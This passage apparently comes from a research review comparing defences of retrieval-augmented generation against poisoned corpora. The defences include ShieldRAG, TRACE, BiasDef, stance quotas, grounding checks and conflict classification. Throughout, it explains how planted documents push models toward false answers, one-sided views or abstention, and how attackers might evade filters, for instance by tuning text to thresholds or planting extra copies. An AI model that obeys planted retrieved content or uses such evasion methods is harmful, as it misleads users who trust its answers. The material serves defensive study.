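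Adding documents that support the right answers worked better than most of the purpose-built defences. With the original corpus and no defence, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions items. Its success rate fell to 11% after the researchers added a moderate number of supporting documents, and to 3% after they added more. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG held up better, falling from 88% to 50% and then 20%. An operator could add such documents for a company's most important questions, but not for every question a user might ask.

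### Searching again before answering

ShieldRAG, the defence that Wei and colleagues propose, first removes passages whose wording overlaps unusually little or much with the question. The generator writes a candidate answer from each remaining passage, and the system turns every candidate into a new search query. The second search excludes the passages that produced the candidates, so a planted claim needs support from other passages. The model then discards unsupported claims from the new evidence, writes down what it knows about the question from training, and answers using that knowledge and the remaining evidence.

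ShieldRAG reduced the success rate of single attacks with five planted documents to between 0% and 11% across three generators and three datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, it also raised accuracy on clean questions from 55% to 63% on HotpotQA, from 79% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 90% on MS-MARCO. But with Mistral Nemo 12B and a different retriever, clean accuracy fell by 2 to 9 percentage points on all three datasets.

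The harder test mixed three kinds of attack, so that the planted documents for one question looked less alike. The next table gives accuracy, then attack success, with five planted documents per question and Llama 3.1 8B as the generator:

| System | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | Model calls per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended RAG | 10% / 88% | 30% / 64% | 36% / 66% | 1 |
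| RobustRAG | 12% / 84% | 29% / 58% | 35% / 56% | 11 |
| TrustRAG | 45% / 21% | 68% / 13% | 75% / 14% | 3 |
| ShieldRAG | 57% / 14% | 77% / 5% | 80% / 10% | 9 |
| Model alone, no retrieval | 56% | 81% | 82% | not reported |

ShieldRAG did best of the defences, but under heavy attack (last row) it was only about as accurate as the model with no documents at all, and TrustRAG was less accurate than that. These defences may therefore owe much of their success to questions that the model could already answer. ShieldRAG is still useful, because it was more accurate than the model alone when the corpus was clean and roughly matched it when the corpus was not. But if the question were about a company's internal prices, the model would have no knowledge of its own to fall back on. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs enough clean evidence in the corpus.

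On Natural Questions, the second search still returned at least one planted document for 58% of questions. The tests used at most five planted documents, and an attacker who planted ten would have replacements for any the system excluded. When an attacker used the first filter's thresholds to rewrite the planted documents, attack success on HotpotQA rose from 20% to 27%.

ShieldRAG takes nearly five times as long as an undefended system. Wei and colleagues consider this a reasonable price for the added protection.

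### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Filtering protects one answer at a time and leaves the planted documents in the corpus. If the operator can trace a bad answer to the documents that caused it, deleting them protects later users too. RAGForensics uses a language model to judge which retrieved texts were responsible, but it can't help until someone suspects the answer is wrong.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for the attacker's answer before the system replies. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each token in a passage pushes the model towards giving an answer:

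$$\text{Influence}(x_i)=\big\|\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x)\big\|$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of one token, $x$ is the whole text and $y$ is a stock phrase that introduces an answer. The value is large if a slight change to the token's embedding would greatly change the probability of that phrase. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and looks for terms that recur across passages. It then repeats the measurement with each recurring term in place of the stock phrase. If influential terms still recur, it raises an alarm and names them. The calculation needs access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a closed model couldn't run it.

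At a sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of PoisonedRAG attacks on three small models, while RAGForensics detected 85% to 99%. TRACE was also faster, taking about one second per question on two of the models, compared with five to nine for RAGForensics. RAGForensics might do better with a larger model as its judge. The terms TRACE named included part of the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on two datasets and over 70% on HotpotQA, so a human reviewer can use them to check for an attack.

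At a more balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. If attacks were rare, say 10 in 10,000 questions, TRACE would catch about 9 of them and raise roughly 1,300 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only as a first screen, followed by a more careful check.

Like GuardRAG, TRACE can mistake agreement among honest passages for an attack. On 17 clean questions for which at least three passages supported the right answer, its false-alarm rate across three models was 39%. TRACE also misses a lone planted document, because it looks for repeated content. Chen and colleagues argue that planting few documents also makes an attack less effective. That is true of PoisonedRAG, but CorruptRAG often succeeds with only one document per question.

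## What protects a system against one-sided evidence?

Two defences published in 2026 reduce the bias that one-sided documents cause. Both change which passages reach the generator, but neither checks whether the passages are true. BiasDef, from Wu and Saxena, discards highly relevant passages that lean differently from the rest. The stance-balancing middleware of Yang and colleagues gives each side a fixed number of places. Both have a serious weakness. BiasDef can discard good, honest evidence, and giving both sides equal space can mislead users when the evidence is unequal.

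### Different wording, same side

Before these defences, the obvious candidate was maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method from 1998 that keeps search results from repeating each other. It picks passages one at a time. At each step it picks the remaining passage $d$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d_j\in S}\mathrm{Sim}(d,d_j)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $S$ is the set of passages already picked, $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the similarity of two texts, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight relevance gets relative to novelty.

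Suppose three passages about a carbon tax all have a similarity of 0.8 to the question, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. MMR has picked the first, which argues that the tax would help the economy. The second argues that the tax would harm the economy, but it shares most of its vocabulary with the first, so their similarity is 0.9 and the second scores −0.05 (0.4 − 0.45). The third argues that the tax would improve public health. Its similarity to the first is 0.4, so it scores 0.2 (0.4 − 0.2). MMR picks the third, and the generator gets two arguments for the tax and none against.

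Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that MMR can penalise retrieving both sides of a topic, because opposing views can be close together in embedding space. Yang and colleagues add that, conversely, documents on the same side can differ a great deal in argument and wording.

Retrieval can also return one-sided evidence without an attacker. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) collected about 3,200 contested questions and measured how often the top five passages covered every main view. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) improved coverage by up to about 10% in four of eight combinations of retriever and corpus, and reduced it by up to about 33% in the other four. Having GPT-4 write out possible views and searching for each one improved coverage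 in six of the eight.

### How older rerankers did against planted arguments

Wu and Saxena tested MMR and two other perspective-aware rerankers, which reorder retrieved passages to vary the viewpoints. SMART also uses a model that detects contradictions between passages. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed the third in *Bias Amplification in RAG*, as a defence against their own Bias Retrieval Reward Attack. It adds random noise to the question's embedding, searches with several noisy versions and favours passages that turn up repeatedly.

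The table gives results for the DeepSeek model on Wiki-Balance, with one to ten planted passages per question. Losses are relative to an undefended system that is not under attack. The last column is calculated from the ratios the paper reports.

| Method | Relevant clean passages lost | Ratio of planted to relevant clean passages, at worst | Reduction in the answers' bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
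| No defence | 15–98% | 98 | none |
| Noisy queries | 22–98% | 20 | 1.05-fold |
| MMR | 47–65% | 0.85 | 1.5-fold |
| SMART | 42–65% | 0.86 | 1.7-fold |
| BiasDef | 6–25% | 0.4 | 6.3-fold |

MMR and SMART kept out many planted passages but also about half of the useful clean ones. The planted passages varied in evidence and style, so penalizing repetition could not exclude them all. Yang and colleagues found a somewhat larger benefit in their own test, where MMR roughly halved the stance score (the average lean of the answers).

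Adding noise to queries barely improved the answers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, noise alone gave mixed results, and with GPT-4o mini it made stereotyped answers slightly more common on one type of question. It worked better when combined with a second stage that gave the generator fairness instructions and chose among several candidate answers.

### How BiasDef chooses what to discard

A planted passage has to be relevant enough to be retrieved and one-sided enough to change the answer. BiasDef looks for this combination in four steps:

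1. The retriever fetches 20 candidates, four times as many as the generator will receive.
2. BiasDef computes each candidate's similarity to the question and its polarization score, the passage's position on a for-and-against axis.
3. It tries a range of relevance thresholds. Each threshold splits the candidates into a less relevant and a more relevant group, and BiasDef measures how much the two groups' polarization scores differ.
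4. It selects the threshold with the largest difference, discards everything above it, and passes on the five most relevant passages from the rest.

The measure in the third step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_L\,\|\,q_R)=\sum_y q_L(y)\log\frac{q_L(y)}{q_R(y)}$$

Here $q_L(y)$ and $q_R(y)$ are the shares of the less and more relevant groups with polarization score $y$. For simplicity, suppose each passage is either for or against. If the less relevant group is evenly split and 90% of the more relevant group is in favour, the divergence is 0.51. If the threshold is so low that honest passages make up half of the more relevant group, the share in favour there falls to 70% and the divergence to 0.09. BiasDef would therefore choose the higher threshold.

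Wu and Saxena prove that this choice is optimal, with no planted passage kept and no honest one discarded, on the assumption that every planted passage is more relevant than every honest one. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of scores among honest passages and $p_2$ the distribution among planted ones. If the threshold is too low and a share $\alpha$ of the upper group is honest, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_1\,\|\,\alpha p_1+(1-\alpha)p_2\big)\le(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)$$

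so any honest passage in the upper group lowers the divergence. A threshold that is too high lowers it in the same way, by putting planted passages in the lower group. The maximum is therefore exactly at the boundary between the two kinds.

The assumption did not fully hold even for their own attack, since 10% to 12% of the passages planted on Wiki-Balance failed to outrank all the honest ones. They also prove that such overlap causes errors that no amount of data can remove, and that the error from having few passages shrinks only as $n^{-2/5}$, where $n$ is the number of passages. Ten times as many candidates would therefore reduce that second error only about 2.5-fold. With only 20 candidates, the experiments are better evidence than the proofs.

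On Wiki-Balance, BiasDef reduced the bias in answers 5.1-fold for Llama 3 8B, 6.3-fold for the DeepSeek model and 8.6-fold for GPT-4.1, averaged over the different numbers of planted passages. The reduction was smaller on datasets with narrower questions, at 4.9-fold on HotpotQA and 2.5-fold on Reddit-Dialogues. BiasDef added 465 milliseconds per question on average. The evaluation is circular here too, because the polarization score used to measure bias also guides the filter.

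BiasDef's failures may also be concentrated in a minority of questions. It removed every planted passage for over 70% of questions, but with five planted passages per question, an average of 19% of the retrieved passages were still planted. If the 70% figure holds for attacks of this size, planted text made up most of what the generator received on the remaining questions.

Wu and Saxena argue that an attacker can't easily escape the filter, because more extreme passages are easier to detect and milder ones shift the answer less. They also expect BiasDef to do well against Topic-FlipRAG, whose edited documents should stand out more clearly. They infer both points from the theorems rather than from experiments.

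### The honest passages that BiasDef removes

As published, BiasDef always looks for a threshold without first checking whether there is an attack. When there is no attack, it can only discard honest passages, which are the most relevant ones available. Recall, the share of relevant clean material that the system retrieves, fell from 0.64 to 0.56 in the unpoisoned system. With one planted passage per question, recall was slightly higher, at 0.58 to 0.60, perhaps because the filter then had a planted passage to remove.

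Some cases may be worse than the average. For a question about vaccine safety, for example, the best matches might be a health agency's statement and two reviews of clinical trials, all reassuring, while the less relevant results are a mix of news stories and opinion. The most relevant results would then lean the same way, which is the pattern BiasDef uses to identify an attack.

Wu and Saxena acknowledge that recall falls and call this a structural drawback that all the defences share. That is a fair reply about average recall, but it doesn't address which passages are lost. This matters because losing the three best sources on a medical question is worse than losing three marginal ones.

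### Two for, two against and one neutral

The middleware of Yang and colleagues sits between the retriever and the generator and controls the mix of views. It doesn't try to find planted documents.

A small classifier (355 million parameters) labels each of the top 20 documents as for, against or neutral on the question. The middleware then selects the two highest-ranked documents for, the two highest-ranked against and the highest-ranked neutral one. If a category has too few documents, the middleware searches down to rank 50, then fills any remaining places by rank. Finally, it adds a warning to the prompt that the documents may over-represent one position, with an instruction for the generator to weigh the strongest evidence on each side and reflect any genuine disagreement.

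To find out which parts mattered, the researchers tested them separately at the two highest doses of planted documents. The table gives the stance scores:

| Planted documents | No defence | Instruction only | Balancing only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14.4%, supporting | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| 14.4%, opposing | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| 18.9%, supporting | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
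| 18.9%, opposing | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Balancing accounted for most of the reduction in lean. The instruction alone removed about a third of the lean when the planted documents were supporting, but only about a tenth when they were opposing. The generator was told to use only the retrieved documents, so the instruction couldn't add arguments that the retriever had left out.

A comparison of balancing with MMR suggests that the mix of views matters more than the number of planted documents. When the planted documents were opposing, MMR let through an average of 0.90 per question and balancing 0.99, but the stance score was closer to zero with balancing alone (+0.038) than with MMR (−0.148). When the planted documents were supporting, the score was only slightly closer to zero with balancing (+0.153) than with MMR (+0.197), and that difference could be due to chance.

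The complete method moved the score towards zero at all four doses and in both directions. The improvement was statistically clear in six of the eight cases, but not at the lowest dose, where there was less bias to remove. At the highest dose, the method left four other generators with scores of +0.045 to +0.063 with planted supporting documents and −0.034 to +0.043 with planted opposing ones. These scores are small, and most are close to or below the main generator's unpoisoned score of +0.043.

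The middleware needs little computation because it makes no extra calls to a large language model. Classifying 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor (1.5% of the typical time to generate an answer) and about a second on an ordinary processor (16%). If the system has to search down to rank 50, the ordinary processor needs almost four seconds.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the middleware made answers worse when there was no attack. GPT-5.4 rated the answers on five-point scales, with no indication of which system had produced them. With the middleware, coverage of the arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51 and relevance from 4.72 to 4.88, while accuracy and support from sources barely changed. Two human annotators rated 50 pairs of answers and also gave the middleware higher average scores on all four measures. All the questions were contested, though, and answers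 to such questions are usually better when they cover both sides.

### When the classifier confuses the sides

The quota depends on accurate labels. On topics that the classifier had not seen in training, its F1 scores (which combine missed and wrong labels, with 1 as perfect) were 0.97 for neutral documents but only about 0.85 for each side. Most errors confused documents for a proposal with documents against it, which is the worst kind of error for this purpose. The neutral score may be too high, because the neutral examples came from Wikipedia and the others from ProCon, so the classifier could have used style as a clue. The training data did include encyclopedia-style rewrites, which should have made that clue less useful.

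The confusion arises partly because a document can support a proposal in negative language. In one of the failures that Yang and colleagues describe, on a question about digital voting methods, two planted documents defended voting machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled both as opposed. They filled the two places reserved for opposing documents, so the generator received four supporting documents, one neutral document and none that were opposed. The defence had raised the number of planted documents from three to four.

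At least one of the five selected documents had a wrong label for 30% of questions when the planted documents were supporting and 23% when they were opposing. To check whether these errors affected the results, the researchers compared these questions with the rest. With the complete method, the remaining lean towards the planted side in the supporting case was +0.032 with errors and +0.021 without them. In the opposing case, it was +0.082 with errors and −0.050 without them. Neither difference was statistically clear, but the groups with errors had only 62 and 49 questions, and in the opposing case the data are compatible with a difference as large as 0.3.

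A better classifier might help. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 mistook one side for the other far less often than Jev, a more specialised model, although the gap was much smaller for errors involving neutral texts. However, the middleware would lose its low cost if it used a large model for every document.

Correct labels don't help if the corpus has no documents in one of the categories. In 10 of 420 cases, the system found no neutral document in the top 50 and used another document for or against instead. A missing side is a bigger risk, which this test avoided by using a corpus with ProCon documents for both sides. Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from each of several retrievers and found every main view for 89% of questions in a large web corpus, but for only 63% in Wikipedia. With the best combination of retriever and corpus,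 the top five passages covered every main view for only 40% of questions. Searching further down the results, as the middleware does, should therefore often find the missing side, but not always.

### Equal places for unequal evidence

Giving both sides equal space can mislead people when the evidence strongly favours one of them, which journalists call false balance. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read different articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Those who read an article with claims on both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

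A fixed quota could have the same effect. Suppose 16 of the top 20 documents say a vaccine is safe, 2 dispute it and 2 are neutral. The quota passes on two documents from each side, so the dissenting share rises from 10% to 40%. If the dissenting documents are planted, the defence strengthens the attack.

Yang and colleagues answer this objection by limiting the method to questions with no universally accepted answer, where evidence supports several positions. That is a reasonable limit for an experiment, but the middleware has no step for checking whether a question qualifies. An operator would need to add one, which would be difficult for questions that are partly settled and partly open. The added instruction helps a little because it calls for balance only if the question is genuinely contested, but it relies on the generator to determine whether that is the case.

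Some generators may resist false balance on their own. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models with sceptical prompts about climate science, and none moved towards treating the two sides as equal. One, a Llama model, instead asserted the scientific consensus about three times as strongly. But the scepticism came from the user, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do if given two retrieved documents on each side and told to weigh them even-handedly.

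BiasDef avoids this problem because it sets no quota. If honest sources overwhelmingly say that a vaccine is safe, a successful defence leaves them in the majority. BiasDef could still discard the best of those sources by mistake.

Agrawal and colleagues propose a third approach, which gives each opinion space in proportion to how common it is in the corpus. They designed it to represent customers' opinions fairly, not to stop attacks, and tested it on seller forums and hotel reviews. It would avoid giving a fringe view 40% of the places and would limit an attacker's influence to the planted share of the documents. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ordinary retrieval gave planted documents a larger share than that.

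An attacker who adds documents changes how common a view is in the corpus. If a topic has 15 documents on each side and someone plants 7 more in favour, the supporting share rises from 50% to 59%, and a system that presents views in proportion to their share of the corpus would reproduce that shift. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the corpus as a fair sample of opinion, which may be false. Even in a clean corpus, the number of documents that make a claim is a poor guide to the evidence for it.

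*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models a propagandist who misleads policy makers by passing on a biased selection of genuine results. The paper notes that journalists who try to be fair by reporting research on both sides are also selecting, and argues that the public needs a complete and unbiased sample of the studies. Five passages can't provide that, however a system chooses them. For questions that research can answer, one systematic review may do more to prevent a misleading answer than any rule for dividing the five places between sides.

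## What protects against induced hallucinations, and can one defence serve all three aims?

The obvious protection against hallucination is a grounding check, which compares each part of an answer with the retrieved passages and flags whatever they don't support. Such checks work moderately well on the errors that language models make unprompted. However, neither they nor any other defences seem to have been tested against documents planted to make a generator invent things. Grounding checks also pass most answers that repeat a planted falsehood. No single defence suits all three aims, because the main defences make incompatible assumptions about the question and its sources.

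### How a grounding check works

LettuceDetect, the detector used to evaluate the Confundo experiment, flags spans of adjacent tokens that each have a probability above 0.5 of being unsupported. Kovács and Recski give an example from RAGTruth in which an answer says that the third quartile splits off the highest 75% of the data, while the passage says the lowest 75%. Human annotators marked only the words "highest 75%", so an ideal detector would flag only those words.

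On RAGTruth's test answers, LettuceDetect had an F1 score of 0.79 for detecting whether an answer contained any hallucination, but 0.59 for locating the hallucinated words. The first score was 0.89 for descriptions of businesses, 0.70 for question answering and 0.60 for news summaries. The detector can check 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor.

A newer method looks inside a language model. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, have an "observer" model read the passages, the question and the finished answer without writing anything. They average the observer's internal activations over the answer's tokens, at a layer near the middle of the model, and a simple classifier turns the average into a probability that the answer contains unsupported content. The observer needs only text, so the method also works on answers from closed models. These are the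 results on RAGTruth:

| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LettuceDetect | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Grounding probe, 14-billion-parameter observer | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Weighted average of both scores | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The observers did much worse when asked directly whether an answer was supported (AUROC 0.42 to 0.73), though the researchers tried only one prompt.

The combined F1 score somewhat overstates the detector's performance because the researchers chose the weights on the test data. Equal weights would have given 0.804. A larger problem is that 35% of the test answers contained hallucinations. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where the share was about 10%, the combined detector's F1 score fell to 0.56-0.58, presumably because false alarms make up more of the flags when real errors are rare.

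RAGTruth's labels are also incomplete. When annotators rechecked 408 of its answers, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, tested several detectors on the new labels. LettuceDetect found only 23% of the hallucinated answers, though 92% of its flags were correct. Their method, which has GPT-4o mini split an answer into claims and check each one, found 72%, with 85% of its flags correct.

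Detection also depends on the kind of error. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five other detectors, which all scored above 0.8 on the HaluEval benchmark but below 0.7 on hallucinations that arose naturally in RAG systems. Nobody knows whether induced hallucinations would be more like the HaluEval errors or the natural ones. On one benchmark, the detectors also scored 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the retrieved text was long.

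### Why a planted falsehood passes

Suppose a user asks about the first moon landing, and the retriever returns only a planted passage that gives the year as 1971 and names Neil Armstrong. A grounding check might treat the answer like this:

| Claim in the answer | In the passage? | Result of the check | True? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first landing was in 1971 | Yes | Passed | No |
| Neil Armstrong was the first to step out | Yes | Passed | Yes |
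| The landing site was the Sea of Tranquility | No | Flagged | Yes |

The check flags only one claim, which is true, and passes the only false one. This is how it was designed to work, because Yu and colleagues explicitly treat the retrieved text as the sole authority. They have good reason to, since a company wants answers about its subscription plans to come from its current policy, regardless of what the model learned in training.

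Retrieving a correct passage alongside the planted one doesn't fully solve the problem. In the first stage of RT4CHART, a claim counts as contradicted if any part of the retrieved text contradicts it. This stage would flag the false answer, 1971, but also the correct answer, 1969, because the planted passage contradicts it. A second stage checks the claim against all the text again and can change the verdict, but with one passage on each side it has little basis for choosing.

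Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured the weakness on a small scale in *Trustworthy RAG*. In 15 of their 100 test cases, they altered the document that the question was based on. Checking the answer against the retrieved documents flagged none of the 15.

This weakness also affects what Confundo's 98% success rate means for a defender. Hu and colleagues counted a response as a success only if LettuceDetect flagged it, but an operator would have to check answers against the passages the poisoned system retrieved. If Hu and colleagues used those passages too, the operator would catch every success. If they used the clean passages, the operator's check would probably pass most of the same answers.

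### Looking for conflict between sources

Giri and colleagues built a fuller system that also checks the documents themselves. It combines three scores between 0 and 1:

$$T=0.4F+0.35C+0.25(1-P)$$

Here $F$ is how well the documents support the answer, $C$ is how consistent they are with each other, and $P$ is the estimated probability of poisoning, based on signs such as suspicious wording and contradictions. The system flags an answer if $T$ is below 0.5. With $F=0.8$, $C=0.7$ and $P=0.9$, $T$ is 0.59, so the answer would pass even though the documents are very probably poisoned. To prevent this, the system reduces $T$ further whenever $P$ exceeds 0.7. In this example it multiplies $T$ by 0.73, which gives 0.43.

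With consistency added, the support check caught 2 of the 15 poisoned cases, and the complete system caught 6, with no false alarms. In separate tests of each kind of alteration, the complete system caught all 15 cases with planted instructions and 8 of 15 with an added contradiction, but only 3 with misleading qualifiers and none with a swapped name or number. Giri and colleagues conclude that swapped facts leave no trace in the text and that detecting them requires outside knowledge. These rates may be slightly too low, because a case counted as poisoned even if the retriever missed the altered document.

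The number of false alarms depended on the generator. With Qwen 3.5 35B, the system flagged 21 to 23 of 85 clean cases, because that model's cautious phrasing lowered the support score. An operator who blocked flagged answers would have withheld about a quarter of the legitimate ones. The checks also added about 15 seconds per question.

*ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that detects, classifies and resolves conflicts before the generator writes anything. The system detected conflicts with an F1 score of 0.887 and answered correctly 5.3% to 6.1% more often than the best earlier system of this kind. These results measure correctness on general benchmarks, so they don't show how well the system would resist an attacker.

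### Comparing with a trusted reference

An operator can also compare the answer with a source that the attacker can't edit, most conveniently the model's own memory. Sui and colleagues propose a defence in which the model answers once from memory and once from the retrieved passages. If the two answers match, the system returns that answer. If they differ, it retrieves more passages and tries again. If they still differ at a set limit, it accepts the answer based on the passages.

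They tested this and five existing defences against two attacks. One sought a chosen wrong answer, and the other planted instructions to respond in a negative tone, scored from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). It is a rare case of researchers testing the same defences on two aims:

| Defence | Success of wrong-answer attack | Accuracy | Tone under the other attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing duplicates | 90% | 100% | −0.34 |
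| Perplexity filter | 68% | 100% | −0.02 |
| Paraphrasing | 54% | 100% | −0.34 |
| Retrieving more passages | 40% | 97.5% | +0.14 |
| Filtering by model memory | 14% | 76.7% | +0.34 |
| Comparing answers, then retrieving more | 12% | 95.5% | +0.16 |

The best defence against one attack may not be the best against the other. Paraphrasing worked better than the perplexity filter against wrong answers, but it seems to have had no effect on tone, whereas the perplexity filter removed most of the negativity. Filtering by memory worked well against both attacks but greatly reduced accuracy, a loss the researchers attribute to recent and specialised questions.

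The tone results may not apply to opinion attacks that use accurate documents. An accurate argument for one side contains no instructions to detect and may be consistent with everything the model learned in training. An outside database could cover facts that the model didn't learn, but the fact-checking tool that Wu and Saxena tried gave no verdict on about 70% of sentences.

### Withholding or repairing answers

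A system can also abstain, or decline to answer, when the evidence is weak. It can do this before generating any text. For example, *SIRIN* (2026) describes a toolkit that can check whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question. A system can also withhold answers that a grounding check has flagged.

Studies of hallucination detectors rarely report how many legitimate questions a system would refuse if it withheld every flagged answer, but this number can be calculated from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026). The paper's detector flagged 916 of RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers, of which 740 contained hallucinations and 176 did not. A system that withheld every flagged answer would refuse 34% of requests, including 10% of those with sound answers (176 of 1,757). The share of hallucinated answers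 among those it showed would fall from 35% to 11%. A typical detector of this kind might do worse, since this one came from the best of five training runs.

A more lenient rule rejects fewer answers but misses more hallucinations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that rejects an answer only if the share of suspicious fragments exceeds a threshold. In one test with the threshold at 40%, the detector accepted every sound answer, but about 27% of the answers it accepted contained hallucinations.

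Mulakkayala and colleagues tried repairing flagged answers instead. Deleting unsupported claims left 64% of the text on average, while rewriting them left 80% but removed fewer hallucinations. Deletion reduced the share of answers judged to contain hallucinations by 39, 26 or 4 percentage points, depending on which of three language models judged them. Human annotators found that only 40% of the claims flagged for repair were unsupported, and the system edited 83.5% of the sound answers that the detector had wrongly flagged.

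All these figures come from ordinary RAG answers. Under attack, abstention has another drawback, because a refusal may be enough for an attacker who only wants to suppress the right answer, as in Confundo's test on an academic's homepage. A refusal is still usually better for the user than a confident falsehood.

### Which defence suits which aim?

The next table classifies the evidence for each family of defences against each aim. "Test" means researchers have measured the defence against that aim, "argument" means the conclusion follows from how the defence works, and "absent" means neither seems to exist.

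| Defence | Factual falsification | Opinion bias | Hallucination induction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | Test: misses most fluent text | Test: catches some planted instructions, misses fluent arguments | Absent |
| Majority voting | Test: works while planted passages are few | Argument: suppresses the smaller side | Argument: helps if the error was planted |
| Removing similar passages | Test: works on groups, can miss a lone passage | Argument: may remove honest sources that agree | Absent |
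| Comparison with model memory | Test: works on familiar facts | Test: works against instructions about tone | Absent |
| Stance quotas and BiasDef | Argument: a quota can give a falsehood equal space | Test: large reduction in lean | Absent |
| Grounding check | Test: missed all 15 poisoned cases | Argument: passes faithful one-sided answers | Argument: should catch invented claims, as it does some ordinary ones |
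| Conflict detection | Test: caught few cases | Argument: honest sources disagree too | Absent |
| Abstention | Argument: helps only if something looks wrong | Argument: avoids taking sides but withholds useful answers | Argument: prevents invention, but may suit the attacker |

The last column has no tests. To run one, researchers would first need an attack that reliably makes generators invent content that is not in any passage.

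Some defences work against each other, so running several together may not cover every aim. Majority voting assumes that a question has one right answer. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages on whether a city should ban cars from its centre, six in favour and four against. A vote would report only the case in favour. If an attacker then added three passages against, the vote would be seven to six the other way, and the whole answer would reverse. A stance quota would give each side two passages in both cases.

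The quota is suited only to questions that are really in dispute. If a date is settled, a vote would discard a lone planted falsehood, while a quota would give it extra space. The operator has to choose one method, because the two would select different passages for the same few places in the prompt.

A grounding check is easier to combine with either method because it acts on the finished answer. It assumes that the sources are trustworthy, which is more plausible once a filter has removed some planted passages. But it conflicts with defences that rely on what the generator learned in training. If every retrieved passage is false and the generator answers correctly from its training, the check will flag the correct answer as unsupported. A repair system that replaces unsupported claims with source text could then replace that answer with the planted falsehood.

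### Classifying the question first

A system could instead identify what kind of question it faces and choose a defence accordingly. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, provide a possible basis for this. They collected 458 queries with results from Google Search, and expert annotators classified how the sources for each query disagreed:

| Relation between sources | Queries | Recommended response |
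| --- | --- | --- |
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the dispute neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the newest source |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source |

Language models often failed to give the recommended kind of response, but did substantially better when prompted to consider the type of conflict first. A defended system could use voting or memory for questions with one answer and stance balancing for genuine disputes, then run a grounding check in both cases.

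If the system misclassified a contested question as factual, it would suppress the minority view, while the reverse error would present a planted falsehood as a respectable position. Classifying misinformation as an update could do the most harm, because the system would then prefer the newest source, and attacks such as CorruptRAG disguise falsehoods as recent corrections.

The benchmark has only five cases of misinformation, too few to measure how often that last mistake would happen. A classifier that never used the misinformation label would lose about one percentage point of accuracy. Cattan and colleagues suggest that such cases are rare because search engines demote unreliable pages, a protection that a private corpus may lack.

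An attacker could also influence the classification by planting documents that make a settled question look disputed, because the label depends on the retrieved passages. Classifying the question without the passages would prevent this but lose necessary information. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the sources give several dates, and only the full articles show that they refer to different events in the company's history. A single label may also be too crude. Cattan and colleagues' classification prompt, reproduced in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), requires exactly one category, but a question about vaccine safety can be settled in some respects and open in others.

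The classifier's average accuracy would be a poor measure of such a system's safety. Suppose the right defence reduces attack success to 10%, the wrong one leaves it at 80%, and the classifier is right 90% of the time. Attacks on random questions would succeed 17% of the time (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80%). But an attacker who could query the system could look for questions that the classifier gets wrong, and succeed on 80% of those. When the classifier is unsure, the safest default may be to show the user the conflicting passages with their sources and dates, although this wouldn't help if the system had retrieved only the attacker's version.

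## Have these aims been pursued against AI systems in public use?

People have pursued at least two of the three aims against public AI systems, with some success. Journalists and researchers have made AI search tools repeat invented facts, companies pay for web content meant to get their products recommended, and chatbots sometimes repeat claims from Russian propaganda sites. The clearest successes involve subjects that hardly anyone else had written about. There seems to be no documented case of planted text making a public system invent content of its own.

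### Invented facts in AI search

In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that presented him as a champion hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, according to Gizmodo, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were repeating the page almost word for word. ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo later asked Google the same question and got a summary stating that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating.

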